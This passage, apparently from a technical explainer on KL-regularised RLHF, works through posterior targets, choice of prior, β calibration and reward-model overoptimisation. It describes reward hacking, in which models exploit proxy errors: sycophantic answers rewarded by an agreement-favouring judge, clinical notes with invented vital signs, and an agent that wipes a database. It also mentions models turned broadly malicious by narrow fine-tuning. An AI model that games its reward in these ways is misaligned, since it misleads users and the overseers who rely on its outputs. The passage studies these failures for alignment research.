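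Protection against bad feedback is the strongest reason to aim for the posterior, because nearly every learned reward is wrong somewhere. But KL measures changes in the probabilities of text, and a small change in those probabilities can have large consequences. *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base*, an online discussion, raises this problem and suggests that training would ideally change the distribution over outcomes as little as possible, not just the distribution over actions. Suppose an agent wipes a database in one run out of a million, and training raises the rate to one in a thousand. If we count only whether the database survives, the change adds about 0.006 nats to the KL. An average reward gain of 0.006β per run would offset the resulting penalty.

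### Agents, luck and exploration

Kirk also asked about models that send queries to a search engine or hold a conversation. For these models, what happens next depends partly on the environment, and the developer wants a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, more than a faithful distribution over texts. Korbak answered that one can view a policy as a collection of distributions, one for each situation, and that collapse onto the best action in each situation is arguably the desired result. The disagreement is then about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of text. For a decision-maker, closeness to the prior may matter only as a means to better decisions. This is a large concession, because tool use has made Kirk's case common.

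Conditioning can also favor bad gambles when results depend on luck. Suppose an agent's prior gives two actions equal probability. One earns 1 for certain, and the other earns 5 with a probability of 10% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If we condition whole episodes on being acceptable at β = 1, the gamble has a weight of 0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9, or 15.7, and the certain reward has a weight of e, or 2.7. The gamble is therefore almost six times as likely under the posterior. This happens because conditioning affects the outcome as well as the choice of action, which raises the probability that the gamble pays off. Korbak notes this optimism bias in connection with Sergey Levine's 2018 tutorial on control as inference, which treats decision making as Bayesian inference. The agent behaves as if the best possible next state will always occur, however unlikely it is.

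The KL-regularised objective avoids the bias if the agent can change only the probabilities of its own actions. Its optimum weights each action by the exponential of that action's average reward, which here favours the certain option by 1.65 to 1. For a single written response with a fixed reward, the posterior and the optimal policy are the same, because there is no random outcome to condition on.

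An agent may also not know the rewards yet. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue et al., 2020) shows that the popular "RL as inference" approximation can then perform poorly on very basic problems, because it accounts poorly for how the agent's actions affect what it will learn.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and 100 presses. One button gives a reward of 1 every time. The other gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal odds. Pressing the unknown button once earns 1 less on average than pressing the known one, but it reveals which kind it is. Half the time, the agent can then earn an extra 1 on each of the remaining 99 presses, so trying it is well worthwhile. But an agent that weights each button by exp(average reward/β) only compares the averages, 1 and 0. At β = 1 it tries the unknown button on 27% of presses. At β = 0.1 it does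 so on about 0.005%, so it will probably never learn which kind the button is.

O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the framework with a small modification that makes it equivalent to an algorithm called K-learning, which they relate to Thompson sampling. A Thompson sampler draws one guess about the rewards from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if that guess were right. It would therefore press the unknown button half the time at first.

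The problem is less serious for a language model whose reward function is fixed and can score any response on request. The target is then fully specified, and exploration matters only for finding good responses. O'Donoghue and colleagues' criticism is stronger when developers must choose which responses to show labellers, or when an agent works in an unfamiliar environment.

### Does fine-tuning condition a predictive model?

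A pretrained model predicts text, and some alignment researchers think it may be safer to ask a predictor what people would write under some condition than to build an agent that pursues a goal. According to the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, a model tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is still a predictor, now conditioned on some observation. Korbak and colleagues' result seems to support this hypothesis, since the optimum of training with a KL penalty is a conditional of the prior.

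The support is rather thin. Almost any model is the target for some reward, so the hypothesis is informative only if someone can state the condition in advance. The formula also covers only the probabilities of responses, so an agent and a predictor with identical outputs would satisfy it equally well. The target conditions each response on its own acceptability, one prompt at a time. It does not determine how a network trained on some prompts will behave on others, and the safety argument depends on that.

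The condition is easy to name for some rewards. A reward for a cat appearing in a camera's view corresponds to a cat being there. A reward for helpfulness is harder, because the model could learn to predict a helpful assistant, an assistant that pretends to be helpful, or whatever text the graders call helpful. Suppose careful experts and flatterers each wrote a tenth of the relevant pretraining text, and graders accept 60% of the experts' replies, 90% of the flatterers' and 5% of everyone else's. Among accepted replies, 32% come from experts and 47% from flatterers. If the graders accepted 60% of the replies from both groups, their verdicts would provide no evidence for one over the other, however many replies they judged.

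One proposed remedy is to ask people to estimate the probability that a response has some definite property, and to use the log of that estimate as the reward. If the estimates are right, the target at β = 1 is the pretrained prior conditioned on the response having that property.

Later evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice can also become malicious on unrelated subjects, as one would expect if fine-tuning selects a kind of author rather than teaching a narrow habit. But this training imitates example responses and uses no KL-penalised reward. A model that is malicious everywhere may also fit the examples better than one that must first recognise a medical question, because failing to recognise one leads to a high loss.

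Other results count against the hypothesis, at least as a description of what training achieves. If training reached the conditional, the outputs of Khalifa and colleagues' models would have stayed more varied, and the ProRL model would probably not have lost so many of its starting model's correct answers. For the reasoning models trained with no penalty, the conditional is not the optimum. They may still behave much like predictors if training changes them only slightly, but Bayes' rule would not be the reason.

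### Choosing between the posterior and the best response

A developer can settle part of the question by experiment. For each of several typical prompts, the developer draws a few hundred responses from the prior and sets aside the one with the highest reward. The developer then picks others at random with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), which roughly imitates sampling from the target. People, or a checker more reliable than the reward, compare the two groups without knowing which is which. If the top scorers are better and nobody misses the variety, the developer should aim for the single highest-scoring response. If they are worse, the reward is unreliable at the top of its range, and the prior's influence improves the responses.

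With a trustworthy yes/no check, aiming for the posterior or for the highest score makes little difference to quality, because a model filtered by the check always passes it. The filtered model's variety helps if the developer plans to sample several attempts. The choice matters more when the score is finely graded. A developer with a reliable score for translations has little reason to want a model that gives the second-best version 30% of the time. For fiction, brainstorming or simulated survey answers, users want the distribution itself, so the posterior is the natural target as long as the prior varies in the right ways.

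An agent should generally maximise J over its own actions instead of imitating episodes that turned out well, because such imitation is subject to the optimism bias. Neither method will reliably stop the agent from wiping the database, since a change that adds only 0.006 nats of KL divergence is too small for a KL penalty to prevent. It is better not to give the agent permission to delete the database.

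## Choosing the prior model and the reward

Two choices shape the target before anyone sets β: which model supplies the prior probabilities, and which score supplies the reward.

### A raw or an instruction-tuned prior

A raw pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer, more questions or a forum signature. Developers therefore often fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use the resulting instruction-tuned model as the prior. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, for example, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started from GPT-3 models that they had trained for two passes over human-written demonstrations.

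The reward has to compensate for whatever the prior lacks. If a raw model gives a usable answer 1% of the time, usable answers need a reward about 4.6β higher than the rest to make up half of the target distribution. If the prior nearly always gives a usable answer, the reward can be used to favor good answers over poor ones.

A raw pretrained model fits the Bayesian reading better as a prior. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that a model remains a predictor of text after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which mostly continues pretraining with more data. They are warier of fine-tuning on the model's own outputs, or on text selected for high scores, because no natural process would have produced such a collection of text.

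Many instruction-tuned models have been through that kind of selection. Reweighting such a model again keeps the earlier reward and its mistakes in the target distribution, as training in rounds does.

Instruction tuning does not necessarily make a model's outputs less diverse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of the data, depending on the model and the dataset. But training on preferences tends to reduce diversity.

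Both kinds of prior pass their biases on to the target. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) considers a prior that favours one of two responses by 99 to 1. Suppose 60% of people prefer the less likely response. At β = 1, with a reward that predicts their choices correctly, the target produces that response only 1.5% of the time. The paper calls the extreme form of this preference collapse, and shows that replacing KL with another divergence of the same general family does not fix the problem. One can doubt that a model should match the proportions of people who prefer each response, but here it almost always produces the one that only 40% prefer.

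### Tempered and pooled priors

A developer can also adjust the prior's confidence. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the prior to a power α, which gives a target proportional to π0(y|x)^α exp(r(x, y)/β). An α above 1 sharpens the prior, as does using the prior's own log-probability as the reward. An α between 0 and 1 flattens it. At α = 0 the prior has no influence, and a negative α favours responses that have low probability under the prior.

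Changing β cannot replace tempering the prior, because responses with equal rewards keep their prior odds at every β. If the prior odds between two phrasings with equal rewards are 100 to 1, tempering with α = 0.5 reduces them to 10 to 1.

When several models could serve as the prior, one can penalise the KL divergence from each, using weights that add up to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum. The weighted sum of the priors' log-probabilities is the log of their weighted geometric mean, so the weighted sum of divergences equals the KL divergence from the normalised geometric mean, plus a constant. The optimum is therefore that mean multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

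The table applies these priors to the three-response example at β = 1. The prior in the last row pools equal parts of the original prior and a second model that assigns probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% to A, B and C.

| Prior | Prior probabilities of A, B, C (%) | Target probabilities of A, B, C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0, 25.0, 5.0 | 29.4, 28.5, 42.1 |
| Tempered, α = 0.5 | 53.6, 32.0, 14.3 | 12.5, 20.3, 67.2 |
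| Tempered, α = 2 | 88.3, 11.3, 0.5 | 69.0, 23.9, 7.1 |
| Pooled | 37.2, 38.5, 24.3 | 5.9, 16.6, 77.5 |

With a geometric mean, any one model can nearly rule out a response by giving it a very low probability. If one model gives a response a probability of 10% and the other 10⁻¹², the equal-weight geometric mean is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ before rescaling, while the ordinary average is 5%. This helps if each model has learned to avoid different things, but hurts if each has learned different facts. If the penalty is reversed to KL(π0‖π), the ordinary average becomes the effective prior, but the reward no longer enters the formula for the optimum through an exponential.

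### Preference scores and automatic checkers

The target depends on the size of reward differences, which preference data often determine poorly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a reward of 6 beats one with a reward of 0 in 99.75% of comparisons, and a response with a reward of 10 beats it in 99.995%. Unless people compare the two strong responses directly, it takes thousands of comparisons to tell these rates apart. Yet at β = 1, the gap of 4 multiplies the prior odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 55. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* makes the general point that a reward model can fit its comparisons perfectly while its scores are wrong by any amount.

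Labels that record only the winner can also make the reward model overconfident, which inflates the scale of its rewards and has the same effect as a smaller β. Gao and colleagues used another reward model as the labeller and always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, however narrow the margin. Because these labels contained no information about confidence, the resulting scores were miscalibrated and had to be rescaled.

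People's preference for familiar text can bias the reward. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025) that annotators favour responses the base model finds likely, even when the responses are matched on correctness. If this bias adds c log π0 to the reward, the target contains π0 to the power 1 + c/β, which has the same effect as tempering the prior. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the prior is cubed. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias, because the reward model would be fitting the annotators' preferences correctly.

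An automatic checker avoids the problem of scale because its score can only be 0 or 1, but it can still be wrong, and the same error rate does more damage on harder questions. If a checker passes every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones, then 15% of the filtered model's answers are wrong on a question the prior answers correctly 10% of the time, and 95% are wrong on a question it answers correctly 0.1% of the time. A smaller β would not help, since the filtered model is already the limit as β goes to zero.

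### How the target amplifies reward errors

The proxy reward is the imperfect score that a developer optimises, and the gold reward is the score it stands in for. Write the proxy as r + δ, where r is the gold reward and δ(x, y) is the error. The proxy's target is then

π̃(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) exp(δ(x, y)/β)

The first two factors are the gold target π*, apart from its partition function. Rescaling therefore gives

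π̃(y|x) = π*(y|x) × exp(δ(x, y)/β) / (average of exp(δ/β) under π*)

Aligning a model to a proxy reward is like aligning it to the true reward and then aligning it again with the proxy's error as the reward. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out. β divides any other error just as it divides the reward, so overestimating a response's reward by 1 multiplies its weight by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

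*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives the resulting loss of expected gold reward as a covariance under the prior. Writing m(y) for exp(δ/β) divided by its average under π*, the formula is

lost gold reward = Cov(r, (exp(r/β)/Z) × (1 − m))

The loss is the negative of the covariance of r and m under the gold target, so it is large when the errors favour responses with low gold rewards and zero when r and m are uncorrelated.

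Suppose the reward model in the three-response example mistakenly gives A a bonus of 3, so that the rewards are 3, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1 the target gives A 89% of the time, B 4% and C 6%. Expected proxy reward is 2.91, close to the maximum, while expected gold reward falls from 0.40 under the unaligned prior to 0.23.

| β | Gold reward of the gold target | Gold reward of the proxy target | Lost |
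|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.23 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 2.74 | 0.20 | 2.54 |

The prior makes the problem worse. A and C have the same proxy reward, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds, which are 14 to 1 in favour of the bad response.

The loss can never exceed the range of the gold reward, which is 3 in this example. It therefore can't keep growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β, as the paper describes, although the factor exp(δ/β) does. The loss can even be negative. A mistaken bonus of 3 for C would raise expected gold reward from 1.55 to 2.84, because it would shift more probability to C, which has a high gold reward. The model would still score worse on J under the gold reward, because it would have moved further from the prior than the gold reward justifies.

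### Heavy-tailed errors

A reward error of 3 can do only limited damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study errors that have no practical limit. (Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. They prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, a model can have an arbitrarily high expected reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the prior.

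A model can raise its expected proxy reward while staying close to the prior by making extreme responses slightly less rare. Suppose the prior produces a response with a proxy reward above t with probability 1/t². A model that produces such responses with probability 10/t, and otherwise behaves like the prior, gains about 10 in expected proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the prior is 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000. If the extreme scores are pure error, the gold reward does not increase, and at t = 1,000,000 the model leaves 99.999% of responses unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Making extreme responses more common does not work this way when the proxy reward is normally distributed under the prior, because they are then so rare that the KL divergence rises with t.

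The exact target also fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the prior, because the normalizing constant Z is then infinite at every β and the target is undefined. Capping the reward makes the target well defined again, but if the cap is very high, a few vastly overrated responses may dominate it.

Light-tailed errors are much less of a problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, expected gold reward under the target grows without limit as β goes to zero. They then tested two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses written by a chat model were roughly normal, but random token strings gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. They also searched for strings that the larger model would wrongly score highly, and found none worth using.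 Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the prior and raise the expected reward by 0.026.

So catastrophic Goodhart was probably not a problem for these reward models. But independence is doubtful, as the paper acknowledges, because a reward model that can overrate long or confident responses makes its errors on particular kinds of response. Rewards for agents, such as money earned, could well have heavy tails. Bounding the reward, for example by replacing each score with its rank among the prior's responses, is a simple precaution, but it doesn't prevent ordinary errors like the mistaken bonus for A.

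### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how much damage ordinary errors in a reward model do. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward instead. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

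Gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and constants a and b that depend on the proxy, the curves were

best-of-N: gain in gold reward = d(a − b d)

PPO: gain in gold reward = d(a − b log d)

The gain on the first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies and those trained on more data gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL.

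If gold reward and error were independent and normally distributed under the prior, the target's expected gold reward would always rise as β fell, although some of the KL would come from favoring responses with high error. Since gold reward instead falls, the errors must be worse among the highest-scoring responses than elsewhere, as with the bonus for A.

These curves describe training runs and best-of-N, not the exact target. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it acted like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, but it is still evidence against expecting the penalty itself to protect against reward errors.

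*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in gold reward and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the effect of data size, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. The best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. Their theory treats responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M normal draws is about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. A budget of K nats separately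 limits the gain to √(2K) standard deviations.

The tests of the formula used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They covered both best-of-N and the target distribution itself, approximated by reweighting 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, with similar results for both methods. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well.

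Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the theoretical ceiling by only about 40%, so more labels of the same kind may improve safety less than developers hope. But the theory assumes that the comparisons are chosen without knowing which responses matter, and that each response has an independent reward, so comparing some responses reveals little about others. Real reward models generalise, and developers can choose what to label, so the gain could be larger in practice.

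### Averaging reward models

Averaging several reward models should cancel some of their errors if those errors differ between training runs. Suppose one of four reward models gives A the mistaken bonus of 3. The average bonus is then 0.75, and at β = 1 the expected gold reward is 1.17, compared with 0.23 for the faulty model alone and 1.55 for a perfect one. Using the lowest of the four scores for each response would remove the error. If all four models make the mistake, neither method helps.

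*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves, for bounded rewards, that as the number n of independently trained reward models grows, expected gold reward approaches the value it would have if the target used their long-run average reward. The gap shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble therefore recovers the gold target if that average equals the gold reward, but converges on a biased target if the models share a bias.

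The experiments are encouraging but mostly test the favourable case. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared averaging the scores with two more cautious rules, one that takes the lowest score and one that subtracts a penalty for disagreement. With 25% of the labels corrupted, best-of-N still over-optimised the average score but not the cautious ones. PPO also needed a small KL penalty to avoid over-optimising the cautious scores. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) got similar gold reward from three separate models and from one network with three output layers, which needs far less compute. But the three outputs share almost all of that network, including its systematic errors.

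Wang and colleagues give a formula for how much shared errors reduce the accuracy of pooled answers. For example, if experts each answer yes/no questions correctly 84% of the time, with normally distributed confidence, pooling ten independent experts gives 99.9% accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling ten gives 91%, and adding more experts cannot raise accuracy above 92%.

Reward models trained on the same comparisons probably have correlated errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases of preference models to patterns in widely used training data. With added examples in which the biased response loses, the average miscalibration fell by 6.9%, but most of it remained.

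### Calibrating the weights

One can estimate how much weight to give the prior and the reward instead of fixing the weights in advance. Wang and colleagues draw candidate answers to a small set of questions, score them with the gold reward, and adjust the two weights, α and 1/β, by gradient ascent to maximize the average gold reward of the reweighted candidates.

One experiment paired a model that answers multiple-choice science questions about images with an artificial reward whose accuracy could be adjusted. It used 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. Without the reward, the model was right 63.4% of the time, or 66.1% if it always gave its most likely answer. When the reward was accurate, calibration set α close to zero, so the answers followed the reward. As the reward got worse, the weight shifted to the prior, and accuracy fell back towards the model's own. Calibration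 gave a negative weight to a reward that was right less than 40% of the time, because the answers it favored were fairly likely to be wrong.

The same method can combine several language models' log-probabilities for an answer. On school mathematics problems, Wang and colleagues sampled up to 200 answers from one small model and used four models to choose among them.

| Model that writes the answers | Alone | Best single-score or equal-weight choice | Calibrated pool, top answer |
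|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from having stronger models judge a weaker model's answers. Calibration adds one to three points, except for the strongest model, where it adds nothing. Phi alone beats every pool in which another model generates the answers, so a developer who can run Phi would do better to use it as the prior.

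Calibration has a more serious limit when the reward is learned. It uses responses sampled from the prior, so it can miss reward errors on responses that are very rare under the prior, and those errors may be the ones that ruin the target distribution.

### Envelope sampling

Suppose 1% of the prior's responses are bad and the proxy overrates all of them. If an expert labelled 100 responses sampled from the prior, only about one would reveal the error, and the proxy would look well calibrated. Optimising the model for the proxy would then make the bad responses common. *How to post-train on a surrogate* describes a better way to choose which responses to label.

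The method starts with all the rewards that differ from the proxy by no more than some assumed amount, each of which has its own target distribution. It gives each response the highest probability that any of these targets assigns to it, then rescales the results to add up to one. The resulting envelope distribution resembles the proxy's target with extra weight on its rarer responses. One way to sample from it is to draw responses from a model already optimised against the proxy and keep the rarer ones more often. Experts label the sample, and the developer corrects the proxy before the final training begins.

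The justification is a bound on how far the final model falls short of the best value of J:

shortfall ≤ (1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error

The variance is measured over the labelled distribution. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a response's probability under any plausible target and its probability of being labelled. The envelope minimizes this ratio. In a simplified case with K bad responses that share a small prior probability ε, the envelope needs on the order of K log K labels, and sampling from the prior needs about 1/ε times as many.

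In the first experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a second model scored them for completeness. The scorer overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model rated eight notes, standing in for physicians, and another rewrote the scoring rules in the light of those ratings. After 128 training updates, the results were:

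| Notes used to correct the scorer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Drawn from the prior | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Drawn from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage, but training against the corrected scorer hardly improved quality.

The second experiment allowed only two answers to each trivia question, the correct one and a wrong one the user had said they believed, so that the target could be computed exactly. The model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Reweighting it at β = 0.25 by a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. The rate was still above 33% after labelling 256 answers drawn from the prior, but fell to 2.1% after labelling 256 drawn from the envelope. Labelling every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the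 prior.

The method assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the proxy, which a developer usually cannot verify. Eight notes rated by a language model are also weak evidence about what physicians would accept. Still, the basic advice is sound and takes little effort to follow. It is to optimise briefly against the proxy before a long training run and have experts read the resulting responses, including the rare ones.

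## Choosing β

β is an exchange rate, in units of reward per nat. At β = 2, a nat of departure from the prior has to bring in 2 units of expected reward to be worthwhile, and at β = 0.5 it only has to bring in half a unit. The rate applies at the margin. The first steps away from the prior earn the most reward per nat, later steps earn less, and the target lies where a further step would earn exactly β per nat. In the three-response example, the target at β = 1 gains 1.15 units of reward over the prior for 0.68 nats. That is an average of 1.7 units per nat, although the last small step earned only 1 per nat.

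| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the prior) | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.308 | 0.168 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.285 | 0.421 | 1.55 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.081 | 0.888 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

As β grows, every weight exp(r/β) approaches 1 and the target approaches the prior. As β shrinks, the weight on the highest reward outgrows the others, and the target approaches the prior restricted to the top-scoring responses. The KL then approaches −log of the total prior probability of those responses, which in the example is −log 0.05, or 3.00 nats. With a learned reward, the highest-scoring of all possible strings is probably very odd.

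Between the two limits, responses overtake one another. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the value of β at which two responses are equally likely under the target:

β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / (log π0(y₁) − log π0(y₂))

β controls the trade-off between likely responses with lower rewards and unlikely ones with higher rewards. In the example, as β falls, C overtakes B at β = 1.24 and A at β = 1.14, and B overtakes A at β = 0.97. Lowering β from 1.25 to 0.95 therefore reverses the whole ranking, while lowering it from 0.05 to 0.01 has no visible effect.

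All of these values depend on the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by c is the same as dividing β by c. The ratio σ/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the prior, is therefore more informative than β alone. If rewards under the prior are normally distributed, the target's KL divergence from the prior is σ²/(2β²). At β = 0.05, this is 2 nats for a reward model with σ = 0.1 and 800 nats for one with σ = 2.

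Some training code also changes the reward scale unintentionally. GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and, in its original form, divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a 0-or-1 reward, that standard deviation is 0.5 when half the group passes and about 0.1 when 1% passes. If the code leaves the KL penalty undivided, the effective β is half its nominal value in the first case and about a tenth in the second. In tests on small models, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that runs with both a strong KL penalty and this division needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither.

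### Setting β for a yes/no check

When the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, β has an exact translation into a pass rate. Let p be the share of the prior's responses that pass. Each passing response has weight exp(1/β) and each failing one has weight 1, so the target's pass rate μ is

μ = p exp(1/β) / (p exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

In other words, the target multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). Solving for β gives

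β = 1 / (log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p/(1 − p)))

and the KL from the prior is μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

Dymetman recommends choosing the target pass rate μ first and computing β from it, because a pass rate means the same thing for every prior. A 90% pass rate needs a β of about 0.23 when the prior passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 when it passes 50% of the time. If the prior already passes 90% of the time, β is infinite. Using the same β for two base models with different prior pass rates therefore sets a different target for each. The table extends the calculation to harder tasks.

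| Prior pass rate | β for a 90% pass rate | KL at 90% | β for a 99% pass rate | KL of the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.218 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 0.147 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 0.109 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.110 | 5.89 | 0.087 | 6.91 |

Dymetman suggests estimating p from a batch of the prior's samples. That works for one prompt, but a training set mixes easy and hard prompts, and the average pass rate is not enough to determine β. Suppose the prior passes 19.9% of the time on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, for an average of 10%. At β = 0.228, the target passes 95% of the time on the first half and 7.5% on the second, so its average is 51% instead of 90%. A better method is to estimate p for each prompt, apply the formula to each, and find the β that gives the desired average pass rate.

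Below a certain point, lowering β hardly changes the target. At β = 0.04, the odds of passing rise by a factor of 7 × 10¹⁰, so a question that the prior answers correctly once in a million attempts has a target pass rate above 99.99%. For any question the prior has a realistic chance of solving, the target at β = 0.04 is practically the filtered model.

### Estimating the curve for graded rewards

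Graded rewards have no such formula, but a developer can estimate the effect of any β from the prior's own responses, before training anything:

1. Draw n responses to a prompt from the prior and score each one.
2. For a chosen β, give response i the share wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/β) / Σ exp(rⱼ/β). (Subtracting the highest reward from all of them first avoids numerical overflow and changes nothing.)
3. Estimate the target's expected reward as Σ wᵢrᵢ and its KL from the prior as Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ).
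4. Repeat with other values of β, using the same responses, and average over prompts.

Each β gives one point on the curve showing the highest expected reward achievable at each KL from the prior. A developer who would rather set a KL limit can use the curve to find the β that reaches it.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves two facts about this curve. The first is that

gain in expected reward = β × (KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*))

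The proof starts from the rearranged formula for the target, r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. The average of r(y) is β KL(π*‖π0) + β log Z over the target and −β KL(π0‖π*) + β log Z over the prior. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the log Z terms, so the gain in expected reward is β[KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)]. In the example at β = 1, the two KLs are 0.680 and 0.469. Their sum, 1.149, equals the rise in expected reward from 0.400 to 1.549.

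That identity is hard to use directly, because both KLs involve the target. The second result needs only the prior. Let g be any score by which one wants to judge the target, either the reward r itself or a more trustworthy measure. Then

gain in g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)/Z), with the covariance taken under the prior

To see why, write the target's average of g as the prior's average of g exp(r/β)/Z. The factor exp(r/β)/Z averages 1 under the prior, so subtracting the prior's average of g leaves the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance. Replacing the averages with sample averages gives the estimator:

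gain in g ≈ Σ wᵢgᵢ − (1/n) Σ gᵢ

The paper's definition of the estimator appears to swap the two rewards in one term, putting g in the exponent and r outside it. Its proofs have them in the correct places. The swap makes no difference when g and r are the same, but it does when one is a proxy for the other. In the example with a mistaken bonus of 3 for A, aligning to the faulty reward at β = 1 lowers expected gold reward by 0.17, while the formula as printed would give a loss of only 0.03.

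A developer who has a trusted score g for the same responses can see how each β would affect what people actually care about. At large β, the gain in g is roughly Cov(g, r)/β, so a positive covariance means that a slight pull towards the reward would help. For the faulty reward, the covariance is −0.30 and expected gold reward is below the prior's at every finite β, so the right remedy is to fix the reward. A good result is less conclusive, since the sample may contain none of the rare responses that the proxy badly overrates.

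*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* tested the estimators with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 responses per prompt on two tasks. A 1-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful text. With β ranging from 0.01 to 10, the reward-KL curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly overlapped over most of their length. The curves from 10 or 100 responses underestimated the achievable reward and stopped at too low a KL.

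A thousand responses are probably enough for mild reweighting but not for strong reweighting. The estimated KL cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.2 for 10,000. It reaches this limit when a single response takes all the weight. The safety curve ended at 9.14 nats, so the end of the curve reflects the limit of the sample as much as the limit of alignment. The weights also become uneven well before the estimate reaches log n. For normally distributed rewards, n weighted responses carry about as much information as n exp(−2KL) unweighted ones, so 1,000 responses are worth about 18 at 2 nats and between 2 and 3 at 3 nats. Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise but not the tendency to underestimate. A simple check is to repeat the calculation with half the responses and trust the curve only where the two results agree.

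### The square-root pattern

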